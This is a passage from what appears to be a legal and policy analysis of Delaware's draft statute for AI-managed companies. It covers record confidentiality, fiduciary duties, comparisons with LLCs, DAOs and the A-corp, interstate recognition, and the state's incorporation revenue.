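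Some of the other periods in chapter 81 extend well past its expiry date. People with claims against a dissolved AIC may have three years from a published notice to sue, and § 8010 requires participants to keep their records for two years after leaving the programme. A company could therefore discard its agent's logs a year before the deadline for a lawsuit that depended on them. These long periods make more sense in a permanent statute, and Secretary Patibanda-Sanchez hopes chapter 81 will become one.

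### What the public could see

The Administrator could inspect any of Harbor Coffee's records on request, and § 8001(10) defines records to include everything the agent receives or produces. Harbor Holdings would have to report adverse events, data breaches and the failure of its innovation. Section 8011 would keep most of this information from the public, because records of an applicant or participant that reach the Administrator or Committee would not be public records, whatever they contained.

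Delaware Code's *Freedom of Information Act* already exempts trade secrets and commercial or financial information "of a privileged or confidential nature" from disclosure. If someone challenges a refusal to release a record, the public body must justify the refusal. The Delaware Department of Justice (2023) found that a board of trustees that had withheld two contracts under this exemption had not supported its claim with sworn facts. It added that treating an entire contract as exempt did not fit the statute's purpose. The Delaware Department of Justice's *Attorney General Opinion 25 IB30* (2025) explains that a body need not attach an affidavit when it first refuses a request, but may have to produce one if the requester petitions or sues.

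Under those rules, a reporter who asked for Harbor Holdings' application might receive it with the supplier prices and software details blacked out. The wind-down plan and the description of risks to neighbours would probably remain. Under § 8011 the reporter would get none of it, and the state would not have to show that any particular page was sensitive.

Complaints may be the most important omission. Suppose one hotel tells the Administrator that Harbor Coffee took its money and delivered nothing. The hotel's letter is arguably not a record "of" the participant, but § 8011(d) treats complaints as confidential even after the state shares them with another agency. A second hotel therefore could not rely on the state to warn it before it paid Harbor Coffee.

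Quinn reported that the exemption raised questions about transparency and accountability. It is also in tension with the state's promise, when Governor Meyer signed HJR 7, that the programme's governing body would ensure "transparency" and "accountability" (Delaware News, 2025). Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez present the agent's log as a safeguard, but under the draft it would mainly help officials and people who had already sued.

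Some information would remain public. The certificate of formation would show each AIC's owner and purpose. The Committee appears to meet the statutory definition of a "public body", so it would have to announce its meetings and record how each member voted. It could close a meeting to discuss confidential documents, but would have to vote in public. Its approval order, which must list the waived rules, appears to be the Committee's own record rather than the applicant's, so a reporter would have a good argument for seeing it. A citizen could ask the Court of Chancery to void a decision made at an unlawfully closed meeting.

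Section 8011(b) lets officials share records with state and federal agencies, foreign regulators, grand juries and the state's auditor or inspector general, but does not mention the General Assembly. A legislative committee might be able to subpoena the files. Otherwise, most members would vote on the programme's future using whatever the Sandbox Committee chose to publish.

No official seems to have explained publicly why the ordinary exemption is not enough. The usual argument for confidentiality in a sandbox is that companies will hide their failures if rivals, customers and plaintiffs' lawyers can read about them. That argument is serious here because a frank account of how an agent ordered the wrong beans for a month would help the state but may not be a trade secret. A description of how someone tricked the agent could also help other attackers.

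These concerns justify protecting some reports for a time, but not every page a company submits. Aviation offers a better model. NASA has long collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from American pilots, and it publishes them after removing details that identify people. Delaware could do the same for AICs, and also publish complaint totals and waived rules under each company's name.

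### How earlier sandboxes performed

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reported in 2017 that its sandbox had accepted 50 of 146 applications in the first two rounds. About 90% of the firms that completed tests in the first round were moving towards a wider launch. In a 2020 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox, compared with firms that had not entered.

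These results suggest that a sandbox can help young companies and reassure investors. They provide much less evidence about whether customers were better off. The 90% figure is also unsurprising, because a regulator had selected the firms from a larger pool. Delaware's programme would need a different measure of success, since its main question is whether businesses run by agents keep their promises and pay for the harm they do.

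In 2020 Utah's Supreme Court opened a sandbox for legal services, in which businesses with non-lawyer owners could offer legal help. The programme's office regularly published counts of the services participants provided and the complaints it received. Complaints of harm were rare, though clients cannot always tell when they have had bad legal advice. The published counts let outsiders follow the test while it was under way. Delaware's draft would permit such reporting but not require it.

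In January 2026 Utah announced a newer AI programme, a test in which Doctronic's software renews some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software could act alone. The Delaware draft has no such trial stage, but the Committee could impose one by requiring a person at Harbor Holdings to check the agent's first few hundred orders.

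## How the AIC compares with existing companies

Harbor Holdings would have reason to accept the test programme's fees, deadlines and supervision only if an AIC offered something an ordinary company did not. An AIC would offer less than the publicity suggests, because Delaware's LLC law probably already lets an owner set up a company that does whatever a computer program decides, as long as a human or another company holds the title of manager.

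| | Corporation | LLC | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who manages | A board of human directors | The members, or managers who are "persons" | An AI agent |
| Number of owners | One or more | One or more | Exactly one |
| Capital the owner must put in | No general minimum | None | Enough to meet a five-part test |
| Who owes loyalty and care | Directors and officers | Managers, unless the agreement says otherwise | The owner |
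| Stated purpose | Any lawful business | Any lawful business | A reasonably detailed description |
| Delaware income tax | As a corporation | Follows the federal treatment | As a partnership |

### Software as director or manager

An AI agent cannot sit on the board of a Delaware corporation. Section 141(b) of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter requires every director to be a "natural person", meaning a human being. Section 141(a) allows a corporation's certificate of incorporation to transfer powers from the board, but only to another "person or persons". Delaware's general definition of "person" covers individuals and organisations, and software is neither.

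LLCs have no boards, and their managers need not be human. Delaware's *Limited Liability Company Act* defines a manager as any "person" that the company's agreement names or designates. Under Section 18-101(14), "person" includes natural persons, partnerships, trusts, corporations, governments and, at the end of the list, "any other individual or entity". An AI agent could qualify only under that last phrase.

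An owner who wanted to name an agent as manager could point out that the list is broad enough to count a committee, and even a "plan", as a kind of association. Section 18-1101 of the Delaware Code also makes it state policy to give "maximum effect" to freedom of contract in LLCs, and says that an old rule that courts should read statutes of this kind narrowly does not apply.

The case against reading "person" to include AI agents is stronger. Courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to those already on it. Everything on this list is a human being or an arrangement through which human beings act or hold property, whereas an AI agent is a product that somebody owns. The AIC draft also supports this view, because it adds AI agents to the definition of "person" for the manager's role, which would be unnecessary if the word ordinarily covered software.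 The draft is only modest evidence of what legislators meant when they wrote the LLC statute decades earlier, and no Delaware court appears to have decided the question.

Secretary of State Patibanda-Sanchez's remark about "human touches" in Delaware's rules also leaves open whether an AI agent could run an LLC there because, according to Government Technology, she was discussing whether an agent could start one. Nay's argument that several states' laws do not clearly bar AI-run companies does not settle the question either, since his article with Patibanda-Sanchez did not say whether Delaware was one of those states.

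An owner can avoid the problem by naming a human or a company as manager and writing an agreement that commits the manager to follow the AI agent's decisions. Formally delegating the manager's powers to the agent would be less legally secure, because Section 18-407 of the Delaware Code lets managers delegate any or all of their powers, but again only to "other persons".

### Who owes loyalty and care

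Someone who manages a business for others ordinarily owes it two fiduciary duties: loyalty, which means putting its interests ahead of their own, and care, which means making decisions attentively. Directors owe these duties to a corporation. Managers owe them to an LLC by default, but the LLC agreement can change them or remove them completely. The agreement must leave in place the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a narrower rule that stops one party from defeating the bargain the others thought they had made.

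The AIC draft instead puts both duties on the owner. It expressly requires only that the AI manager comply with the operating agreement and the statute. This makes practical sense because the owner chooses the agent and can alter it.

The owner's duty of loyalty to an AIC would still be unusual, because Delaware's courts generally let the directors of a solvent, wholly owned subsidiary run it for the parent's benefit. Suppose the Pennsylvania wholesaler also owns a roasting company, and Harbor Holdings alters its agent to buy every bean from that roaster at 20% above the market price. Anyone involved in an ordinary solvent subsidiary would have little reason to complain about this, but the owner of an AIC would appear to have breached its duty of loyalty.

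However, the owner may be able to remove that duty through the operating agreement. Section 81-205 of the Delaware General Assembly draft lets the agreement govern "the rights and duties of the member", and its list of rules that the agreement may not change omits § 81-405, which imposes duties of loyalty and care. The agreement could not excuse bad faith, intentional misconduct or a willful violation of law, but it could apparently excuse ordinary carelessness. Harbor Holdings would have good reason to include a clause that does so, since no other owner could object. Adding § 81-405 to the list would prevent such a clause.

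Enforcement would also be weak. When a Delaware corporation becomes insolvent, its creditors can sue the directors on its behalf for breach of duty, as the state's Supreme Court confirmed in *North American Catholic Educational Programming Foundation v. Gheewalla* (2007). In *CML V v. Bax* (2011), the court held that an LLC's creditors cannot, because the LLC statute allows only members and people to whom they have assigned their interests to bring such suits. The AIC draft is stricter still, since only the member may sue in the company's name.

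Human beings might owe these duties in another way. In *In re USACafes* (1991), the Court of Chancery held that when a company manages a partnership, the company's directors owe duties to the partnership because they control its property. By the same reasoning, the wholesaler's executives might owe Harbor Coffee a duty not to enrich themselves at its expense. A receiver winding up Harbor Coffee would be the person most likely to bring that claim.

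### Capital, investors and tax

The rules on capital differ most. A person can become the sole owner of an LLC without contributing anything, under § 18-301(d) of the Delaware Code. The main limit on taking money out is § 18-607, which forbids distributions that would leave the company's liabilities above the fair value of its assets. Before the fire in the earlier example, Harbor Coffee had assets of $700,000 and debts of $400,000. As an AIC, it could pay its owner just under $50,000. As an LLC, it could pay up to $300,000 under this rule, although creditors might be able to undo a payment that left it unable to pay its bills.

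The single-owner rule would make an AIC awkward for a start-up. Unlike an LLC, an AIC could not sell a stake to an investor, promise one to an employee, or make the agent's developer a member with a share of the profits. Investors would have to buy stakes in Harbor Holdings instead, under the ordinary LLC rules. That might work well enough, but the new statute would then not cover the relationships most likely to produce disputes.

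Harbor Holdings would have much less freedom in writing an AIC's operating agreement than an LLC's. The agreement could not change the statement of purpose, the grounds on which a court may dissolve the company, or the requirement that an AI agent manage the business. These restrictions would protect outsiders and keep the AIC recognisable as a test, but they would also remove the flexibility that attracts many businesses to LLCs.

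The tax clause looks like a mistake. Federal rules ordinarily ignore a company with one owner and tax the owner directly, unless the company chooses to be taxed as a corporation. Delaware treats LLCs the same way. Section 81-801 would instead class every AIC as a partnership for state tax, although a partnership by definition has at least two partners. The profits would usually reach the same taxpayer, but the AIC might have to file a state partnership return with no matching federal one. If it chose to be taxed as a corporation, the federal government would tax the company on profits that Delaware attributed to the owner. Copying the LLC rule would solve this. An AIC would also pay an annual tax of $1,000, compared with $400 for an LLC.

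### An LLC that always follows its software

The wholesaler could instead form Harbor Coffee as an LLC, outside the sandbox. It could name its bookkeeper as manager and require her, in the LLC agreement, to carry out whatever the agent recommends. She could then approve the day's orders each morning without reading them, or let the agent place them itself, since Delaware already recognises contracts that electronic agents form without human review. A hotel that bought the coffee would notice no difference between this LLC and an AIC.

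Under existing law, a company run by an AI agent could already open, sell to individuals, take on investors and trade indefinitely. It would not have to keep a minimum sum in the bank or name its owner on its public certificate. No statute would presume that it knew everything its agent could derive.

The AIC's clearest advantage is that it needs no bookkeeper. This saves her wages, but more importantly, it removes someone a victim could sue. If a bookkeeper approved a sixteen-hour shift and the exhausted driver hit a cyclist, the cyclist could argue that she was personally negligent. If an AIC approved the same shift, there would be no equivalent person to sue unless someone at the owner or the developer was at fault. This benefits the people who run the business and disadvantages the cyclist.

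The bookkeeper would also owe duties to the company. Section 18-406 protects a manager who relies in good faith on reports from employees, or from "any other person" whose expertise she reasonably trusts. An AI agent is probably not a person for this purpose either. She could argue that the agent's saved analyses are company "records", on which a manager may also rely, but a careful lawyer would have the agreement waive her duties. The waiver would not affect the cyclist's claim.

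Unlike an LLC outside the programme, an AIC could also obtain exemptions from state rules. An exemption would help if a permit required a human manager, since a bookkeeper who approved everything without reading it might not count as one. The draft's limits on piercing the corporate veil would give owners little extra protection, because Delaware's courts rarely pierce it.

Most businesses would therefore do better with the LLC. But the LLC would not be better for the state, because a company with a passive human manager looks like any other in the state's files, so officials would have no way of knowing that software was making the decisions.

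### Companies with no members

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that an LLC can do without human owners as well as human managers. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) noted that anyone or anything with the right cryptographic key can spend bitcoins, whereas a bank account belongs to a person or an organisation. Software that manages a network of vending machines could therefore control its own earnings. Bayern suggested an LLC with no members as a suitable legal structure for such software.

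*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes how a founder could put an LLC under the control of software. The founder forms the LLC, becomes its only member, and adopts an operating agreement under which the company acts as the software determines. The founder then transfers to the company any equipment and intellectual property the software needs, and resigns. Regulators and courts could still act against the company, but nobody inside it could overrule the software.

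The lawyer Matthew Scherer objected to the last step, arguing that courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member had left, even if a literal reading of the statute allowed it, because legislators never intended that. Bayern replied that judges would find it much harder than Scherer thought to strike down a structure that followed the statute's terms. He also pointed out that lawyers once regarded the one-owner company, now common, as a dubious loophole.

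Scherer has the stronger argument under Delaware law. Under § 18-801(a)(4) of the Delaware Code, an LLC with no members dissolves unless a new one joins within 90 days or "such other period" as the agreement sets. The statute does not plainly forbid a founder from setting that period at 99 years. But the new member's membership must take effect from the moment the last member left, so the legislature was evidently providing for a gap between owners, such as the months after a sole owner's death, and not for a company meant never to have another owner.

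Bayern has an alternative that fits the Delaware statute better. The founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and resigns from both. Each company always has a member, so the dissolution rule does not apply. Delaware allows one LLC to be a member of another and does not require members to contribute money.

Another approach keeps human members but leaves them practically unable to act. Bayern (2019), writing on the University of Oxford's law blog, asked how a memberless company differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously. The question is fair because the law routinely tolerates deadlocked companies. One difference is that the members could still inspect records or ask a court for help, unless the agreement had removed those rights too.

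In *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (Cambridge Blog, 2021), Bayern said that regulators would find it very hard to prevent such structures. His claim is more convincing about detecting them than about closing them down, because Delaware's Attorney General can ask the Court of Chancery to cancel an LLC that misuses its powers. Every LLC must also give its registered agent the name of a human contact, although this can be a hired lawyer.

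In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki accepted that Bayern had shown how to give an algorithm legal personhood. But he feared that companies controlled by algorithms would do best in crime, where having no human to arrest is an advantage. He also doubted that any one government could stop them, because a company can move to a friendlier jurisdiction.

Bayern's basic method would not work under the AIC draft, because an AIC without a member dissolves at once, even if its operating agreement provides otherwise. The draft does less to prevent circular ownership.

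President Milei's proposal for Argentina would openly allow ownerless companies of the kind Bayern describes. Somebody must supply a company's first money, add more after a loss, and choose a new agent if the developer withdraws the old one. Delaware's draft provides for these needs by requiring an owner, and the effect of Milei's proposal would depend on how it provides for them. A company with no owner could meet them only with its own funds and software, so its creditors would depend entirely on what it had already earned or borrowed.

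### Wyoming's law for decentralized organisations

In 2021 Wyoming adapted the LLC for decentralized autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO's members typically hold digital tokens and vote online, and its rules run on a blockchain as programs called smart contracts. If the members vote to pay a supplier, the program can release the money without a treasurer. If a DAO never forms a company, a court may treat it as a general partnership, in which every partner is liable for all the debts. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), a federal court in California let a lawsuit against token holders proceed on that theory.

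Years before Delaware's draft, Wyoming let a DAO register as an LLC and choose management by its members or by algorithm. The algorithm in a DAO is a smart contract, which carries out instructions that people wrote in advance, so anyone who can read the code can see what it will do. The AI agents in Delaware's draft use language models, and nobody can tell from a model's files which coffee supplier it will choose next month.

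That difference explains some of the contrasts between the two texts. Wyoming required a DAO's public filing to identify the smart contracts that managed it. An AIC's certificate would not name its agent, although a supplier would learn much less from an agent's name than from the identity of a smart contract. Wyoming also provided that a smart contract would generally prevail over conflicting terms in the company's founding document. Delaware's draft instead requires the agent to obey the operating agreement, which is safer when the owner cannot fully predict the software's behaviour.

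The two laws also differ on ownership. Wyoming designed its form for groups of members who might never meet, and those members owed each other no fiduciary duties unless their documents said otherwise. To become an AIC, a DAO would have to give up shared ownership, which is its main purpose.

### The A-corp and Werbach's register

Arbel and colleagues propose the A-corp, a corporation that humans own and AI runs. It looks more like an AIC than any of these do, but its purpose is more ambitious, because they want the law to influence the AI systems themselves as well as their owners.

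They distinguish between two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification ties each action by an AI system to a human who may have to answer for it. "Thick" identification sorts AI systems into lasting units with consistent goals, so that a penalty falls on the system that misbehaved and not on another copy. They consider thick identification necessary because agents will sometimes cause harm without asking or telling any human. A competent agent, conscious or not, would avoid behaviour that led to a penalty if the penalty made its goals harder to achieve.

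Property is meant to make thick identification work. An AI system needs money and computing power to achieve almost anything, and an A-corp would hold both. The systems controlling the A-corp would share access only with systems that had the same goals, since other systems might waste the resources. Arbel and colleagues expect that, over time, each A-corp would behave like a single actor that responds to incentives.

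The mechanism depends on an agent having something to lose. An AIC's agent would have very little, because the owner could withdraw surplus money, rewrite the agent's goals or replace it at any time. A fine on Harbor Coffee would give Harbor Holdings a reason to choose better software, but it would not deter the agent in the way the A-corp is designed to. Making the agent more secure would strengthen the incentive, but it would also make a badly behaved agent harder to remove. Delaware's choice to leave the owner in control seems right while developers cannot reliably control what goals their systems pursue.

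Arbel and colleagues also think voluntary adoption would not be enough, and they discuss legal mandates. The operators with the most to hide would be the last to sign up. Delaware's programme is voluntary, so it would have the same weakness.

Werbach would register the agent instead of creating a company for it to run. His basic tier would give each agent a unique identifier, much as financial markets give one to every security. The standard tier would also record defined attributes. At the top tier, the operator would also post the surety bond and adopt a "Ricardian contract", which both people and computers can read, for resolving disputes. The register would run on a blockchain.

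This would fill a gap in the AIC's certificate, which doesn't name the software. It would also cover far more agents, because those working inside ordinary LLCs could register too. Delaware could combine the two ideas by requiring every AIC to use a registered agent in Werbach's sense. A hotel could then check whether the software selling it coffee had caused trouble at another company.

### Whether other states would honour an AIC

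Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts generally apply the law of a company's home state to relations among the company, its owners and its managers. Without the doctrine, a business operating in fifty states could face fifty different rules about who was in charge. A Pennsylvania judge deciding whether Harbor Coffee's agent could approve a payment to Harbor Holdings would probably apply Delaware's statute.

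Bayern argues from this doctrine that if one state permits an autonomous company, the company could probably operate in others. He is probably right about internal management, but the doctrine does not exempt a company from other states' laws. The State of Delaware gives the example of a Delaware corporation with mines in ten other states, which must obey the mining laws of all ten. Pennsylvania could likewise require every food warehouse to have a human supervisor, and an exemption granted by Delaware's Sandbox Committee would not override that requirement.

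Under section 81-104 of the Delaware draft, Delaware law would govern an AIC's internal affairs, its owner's liability for its debts, its contracts, and its liability in tort. However, a contract may choose another state's law, and Delaware law applies to tort claims "unless principles governing choice of law require otherwise", which they often will. If Harbor Coffee's van injured a cyclist in Philadelphia, a Pennsylvania court would almost certainly apply Pennsylvania law to decide whether the company was negligent and how much it owed.

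If the company could not pay, the cyclist might ask the same court to hold Harbor Holdings liable. Courts usually apply the law of the company's home state to an owner's liability as well, even when the victim is a stranger, and many states' statutes expressly require this for LLCs formed elsewhere. Delaware's liability shield would then apply to Harbor Holdings, but so would its exceptions, including the duty to top up the company's capital. The cyclist's lawyers might prefer Delaware's rules to Pennsylvania's.

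A statute about LLCs might not cover an AIC, which is a different legal form. LLCs once had a similar problem. Wyoming created the LLC in 1977, but few businesses used it for a decade, partly because nobody knew whether other states would respect its liability shield. The doubt faded only after a favourable federal tax ruling in 1988 led the remaining states to pass their own LLC statutes.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez compare the AIC with two newer forms, the series LLC and the public benefit corporation, which they say met resistance and then spread widely. The public benefit corporation is a weak precedent because it changed what directors may consider but did not change owners' liability. The series LLC, which Delaware has allowed since 1996, is a closer precedent because it divides one company into compartments, each liable only for its own debts. But many states still do not let anyone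 form one, and lawyers still warn clients that courts in those states might not respect the divisions.

The federal Constitution would not guarantee the AIC's shield either. Its Full Faith and Credit Clause requires states to honour each other's court judgments almost without exception, but it gives them more latitude with each other's statutes. A state with a real connection to an accident may usually apply its own law. Pennsylvania would therefore have to respect a final Delaware judgment that Harbor Holdings owed the cyclist nothing, if the Delaware court had authority over her. If she sued in Philadelphia first, Pennsylvania would probably not have to reach the same result.

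The drafters seem to have expected some difficulty outside Delaware. Section 8003(a) describes the programme as giving access to the market "in this State", and § 8012(c) lets the Sandbox Committee make agreements with other states and foreign regulators so that participants can operate there. An agreement with a regulator could settle which permits Harbor Coffee needed in Pennsylvania, but it might not bind a Pennsylvania judge hearing the cyclist's case. The company would be safest keeping its vans in Delaware until Pennsylvania's legislature or courts dealt with the question.

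## Delaware's incorporation business and what the state could gain

Delaware earns about 30% of its revenue from companies, most of which do their business elsewhere. An American business can choose any state as its legal home, even one where it has no office. The Pennsylvania wholesaler could form a Delaware LLC online, hire a registered agent in Wilmington and never visit. It would owe Delaware an annual tax even if it sold nothing, and the state would not have to provide it with services such as roads.

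The wholesaler would mostly be paying for Delaware's legal system. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report* credits the state's popularity to its business statutes, the Court of Chancery, lawyers who know both, and an office that can process almost any filing within 30 minutes. Past lawsuits involving the many companies already there also help lawyers predict how new cases will turn out.

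At the end of 2025, Delaware was the legal home of 2,287,728 entities, more than two per resident. They included 1,653,329 LLCs, 425,765 corporations and over two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Businesses formed 334,461 entities there that year, 15% more than in 2024.

Corporations pay a franchise tax based on the number of shares they may issue, or on a formula that also counts their assets. The largest pay $250,000 a year. LLCs and limited partnerships pay a flat sum, which House Bill 400 raised from $300 to $400. Governor Meyer signed the bill on May 21, 2026. The Delaware General Assembly's *Fee Impact* (2026) estimated that the bill's increases in annual taxes and minor fees would bring in $142 million a year.

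The table gives the amounts, in millions of dollars, from DEFAC's *General Fund Revenue Worksheet* (2026). DEFAC is the council that makes Delaware's official revenue forecasts. The state's fiscal year ends on June 30.

| | 2025, actual | 2026, forecast | 2027, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franchise tax on corporations | 1,324.4 | 1,338.0 | 1,344.0 |
| Tax on LLCs and limited partnerships | 522.1 | 575.0 | 712.6 |
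| Companies' filing fees | 171.4 | 185.0 | 179.5 |
| Fees for lenders' filings | 32.5 | 35.0 | 33.0 |
| Refunds | −20.2 | −22.0 | −10.0 |
| Total | 2,030.2 | 2,111.0 | 2,259.1 |
| Share of state revenue | 30.3% | 30.3% | 31.3% |

News reports usually round this share up to a third. Delaware House Democrats' *Harris Introduces Legislation to Modernize Delaware’s Corporate Fee Structure* (2026) put it at 37%, or $2.56 billion. That figure may include unclaimed property, such as uncashed dividend cheques, which Delaware can often collect from companies incorporated there when nobody knows the owner's address. Spotlight Delaware reports that incorporation income has long been the standard explanation for how the state manages without a sales tax.

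### Texas, Nevada and Senate Bill 21

In January 2024 a Chancery judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, then worth about $56 billion. Musk moved SpaceX and Tesla to Texas that year. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025, but by then other companies had also left Delaware. They include Dell, Coinbase and Dropbox, according to Spotlight Delaware.

Texas and Nevada compete partly by making it harder to sue the people who run a company. Nevada generally protects directors unless they committed fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law. Since 2025 Texas has let listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the shares before they can sue on the company's behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake would be worth $30 billion.

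Delaware responded in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which became law about five weeks after its introduction. It deals mainly with conflicts of interest. Suppose a controlling shareholder wants to sell the company a warehouse he owns. Under earlier case law, a judge would usually examine whether the deal was fair unless both an independent committee and the other shareholders had approved it. Under SB 21, either approval is enough for most deals, but a controller who wants to buy out the other shareholders still needs both. The law also narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records.

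In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* (2026), shareholders argued that the law unconstitutionally took power from the Court of Chancery and wiped out claims they already had. Delaware's Supreme Court rejected both arguments, so the legislature has wide freedom to rewrite company law when it fears the state will lose business.

It is hard to tell how much business Delaware has lost, because the Delaware Division of Corporations report gives formations and year-end totals but not departures. Delaware had 401,760 corporations at the end of 2024 and gained 74,716 in 2025, yet finished the year with 425,765, so about 50,700 left the register. About 52,300 left in 2024, so there was no mass departure in 2025. Most of these corporations probably dissolved, merged or stopped paying their tax, and a few dozen departures by well-known companies would not be visible in the totals.

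Those departures would also cost Delaware little directly, because the franchise tax has a ceiling. A widely shared Newsmax headline put the departing companies' combined market value at $3 trillion, but if a hundred companies that pay the maximum tax left, the state would lose $25 million a year, a little over 1% of its incorporation revenue.

Delaware's share of first-time listings on American stock markets fell from 81.4% in the Delaware Division of Corporations' *2024 Annual Report* to "nearly 70%" in the following year's report, though the two reports may not count listings in the same way. Secretary of State Patibanda-Sanchez said most of the companies that went elsewhere had incorporated abroad, particularly in the Caribbean, rather than in another state.

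Franchise tax receipts have also barely grown. The number of corporations rose by 6% in 2025, but DEFAC expected the tax to bring in only 1% more. That is about $570 for each additional corporation, compared with an average of about $3,300 for existing ones. Either the new corporations are small or some large taxpayers have left, but the published totals don't show which. Rick Geisenberger, a former state finance secretary, called two flat years during a strong stock market "totally unprecedented". The Caesar Rodney Institute, a think tank critical of the state's finances, calculates that, after inflation, franchise tax revenue has fallen by about 6% since 2021, while the number of entities has risen by 25%.

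The subject is politically sensitive. Meyer dismissed a member of DEFAC who had questioned the lack of data on the industry, and Patibanda-Sanchez presented the 2025 figures at the council's next meeting. A month later, she told the AI Commission how a new kind of company could help the state's finances.

### What AICs would pay

Patibanda-Sanchez said that if a new entity form came out of the sandbox, it would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues", according to Spotlight Delaware. She also compared the fees for forming AICs to those the state already charges for forming LLCs. The sandbox test itself could not come close to producing a huge benefit to state revenues.

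One per cent of Delaware's incorporation revenue for fiscal year 2026 is $21.1 million. Raising that much would take about 21,100 AICs at the draft's annual tax of $1,000, or about 52,800 LLCs at $400 each.

If the sandbox admitted 50 companies, as many as Britain's did in its first two rounds, they would together pay $50,000 a year. Delaware collects that much from its existing companies about every 12 minutes, and a single corporation at the top rate pays five times as much a year. Under § 81-802 of the Delaware General Assembly draft, the first payment is due on June 1 of the year after formation, so a company formed for a two-year test would pay only two or three times.

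The other charges would make little difference. The application fee is limited to covering the programme's costs, so the state could not profit from it. Section 81-110 lets the Secretary of State set filing fees but gives no amounts. Even a $1,000 formation fee, paid once by each of 50 companies, would raise only $50,000.

A successful permanent form could matter more. The 21,100 AICs needed for 1% of revenue equal about 9% of the LLCs formed in 2025, and Delaware might reach that number over several years if many small businesses wanted a software manager. Some owners would pay for two entities. The wholesaler, for example, would owe $1,000 for Harbor Coffee and $400 for Harbor Holdings. If every AIC came with a second entity like this, about 15,100 AICs would be enough.

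But some AICs would replace LLCs that their owners would otherwise have formed in Delaware. If the owner already had a Delaware company, each replacement would add only $600 to the state's income, so raising the same 1% would take about 35,200 replacements. The legislature can raise money more easily by adding $100 to the LLC tax and increasing some minor fees, which it expects to bring in the same amount that 142,000 AICs would pay. According to the Delaware House Democrats release, LLC formations did not fall after the previous increase, in 2014.

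### Does it pay to be first?

Incorporation brings Delaware tax revenue and provides a living for lawyers, registered agents and their staff. The Secretary of State and the General Assembly asked the University of Delaware to study its effect on jobs and economic activity. *Examining the corporate franchise's impact on Delaware's economy* (Bouthier, 2026) covered the resulting report on December 4. If AICs became common, Delaware's lawyers could write the standard operating agreements and its judges could decide the leading cases.

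That would be a good reason to develop the form but a weaker reason to hurry, because Delaware has often done well by following other states. In the 1890s, New Jersey attracted big corporations with permissive laws, which Delaware largely copied in 1899. New Jersey tightened its rules in 1913 and lost its lead. Delaware adopted the LLC fifteen years after Wyoming and now has 1.65 million of them. Maryland passed the first state law for benefit corporations in 2010, and Delaware followed three years later.

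Businesses wanted Delaware LLCs because the state's courts and lawyers were already good, not because early LLC precedents drew them there. Being first could matter more for AICs if the Court of Chancery heard the early disputes and its precedents attracted later companies. But Delaware would keep its existing advantages even if Nevada passed an AI company law first, so it has time to run a long test and publish the results.

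The Innovation Attorney asks whether the state's $2 billion stake in incorporation will push legislators to make the AIC permanent before courts have answered the basic questions. The test would bring in too little income to have that effect, but the hope of leading a new market might. Delaware has acted quickly before, passing SB 21 in five weeks when it feared losing its existing incorporation business.

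Delaware also has a financial reason to be cautious. If a badly run AIC programme damaged the state's reputation enough for 85 of its highest-paying corporations to leave, Delaware would lose as much revenue as 21,100 AICs would bring in. They are unlikely to leave, since a large corporation has little reason to care about rules for another kind of company, but the state's reputation is worth far more than the fees from a test.

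### Two accounts of competition between states

Scholars have argued for half a century about whether this kind of competition improves company law. William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974) that it made the law worse. Managers usually decide where a company incorporates, and states want the fees. Cary believed Delaware had therefore written rules that favored managers at shareholders' expense, and that other states had copied them in a "race for the bottom". He wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

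Ralph Winter replied in *State Law, Shareholder Protection, and the Theory of the Corporation* (1977) that investors would pay less for shares in a company if its state's law let managers enrich themselves. The company would then find it more expensive to raise money, and its low share price would make it easier to take over. Managers would therefore have good reason to choose a state whose law served shareholders. Roberta Romano added in *Law as a Product* (1985) that Delaware's dependence on incorporation revenue makes it more trustworthy, because a state with so much to lose will keep its law up to date.

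The evidence is mixed. Robert Daines found in 2001 that Delaware companies had been worth more than similar companies incorporated elsewhere, but Guhan Subramanian reported three years later that the difference had disappeared by the late 1990s. Both sides can also cite SB 21. Critics say Delaware weakened shareholders' rights to stop controlling shareholders from taking their companies elsewhere, while the Delaware Division of Corporations report presents the same changes as a balance between managers' freedom and investors' protection. The number of new corporations formed in Delaware rose by 28% in 2025, but most are probably too small to have chosen the state for its rules about controlling shareholders.

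Cary's worry and Winter's answer both concern conflicts between managers and shareholders. Neither fits an AIC well, because an AIC's only owner would control its manager. A bad rule would therefore mainly hurt people outside the company.

Some of them could still protect themselves as Winter described. A hotel that sees "AIC" in a supplier's name can refuse to pay in advance or ask the wholesaler for a guarantee. If enough customers did this, owners would want a statute that made AICs trustworthy, and Delaware would have a reason to supply one. The draft's capital rules might then be a selling point.

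The printer whose building burned down never had that choice. Lucian Bebchuk argued in *Federalism and the Corporation* (1992) that competition between states works badly when a rule affects people who have no say in where a company incorporates. A state that competes for owners' business has little reason to consider losses that fall on others. If a permanent AIC law let Harbor Coffee operate in Philadelphia, Delaware would collect its $1,000 while a Pennsylvania business might bear the uninsured losses from a fire. If an AIC becomes insolvent, the draft gives the annual tax first priority, so Delaware would be paid before the printer.

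The sandbox would hide much of this problem, because most victims would probably live or work in Delaware, and its legislators would hear from them. Once AICs could trade nationally, Texas or Nevada could offer a similar company without the duty to top up its capital. That duty protects strangers more than any other clause, and it is also the clause owners would most like to avoid. Delaware would then have to drop the duty or lose fees to those states.

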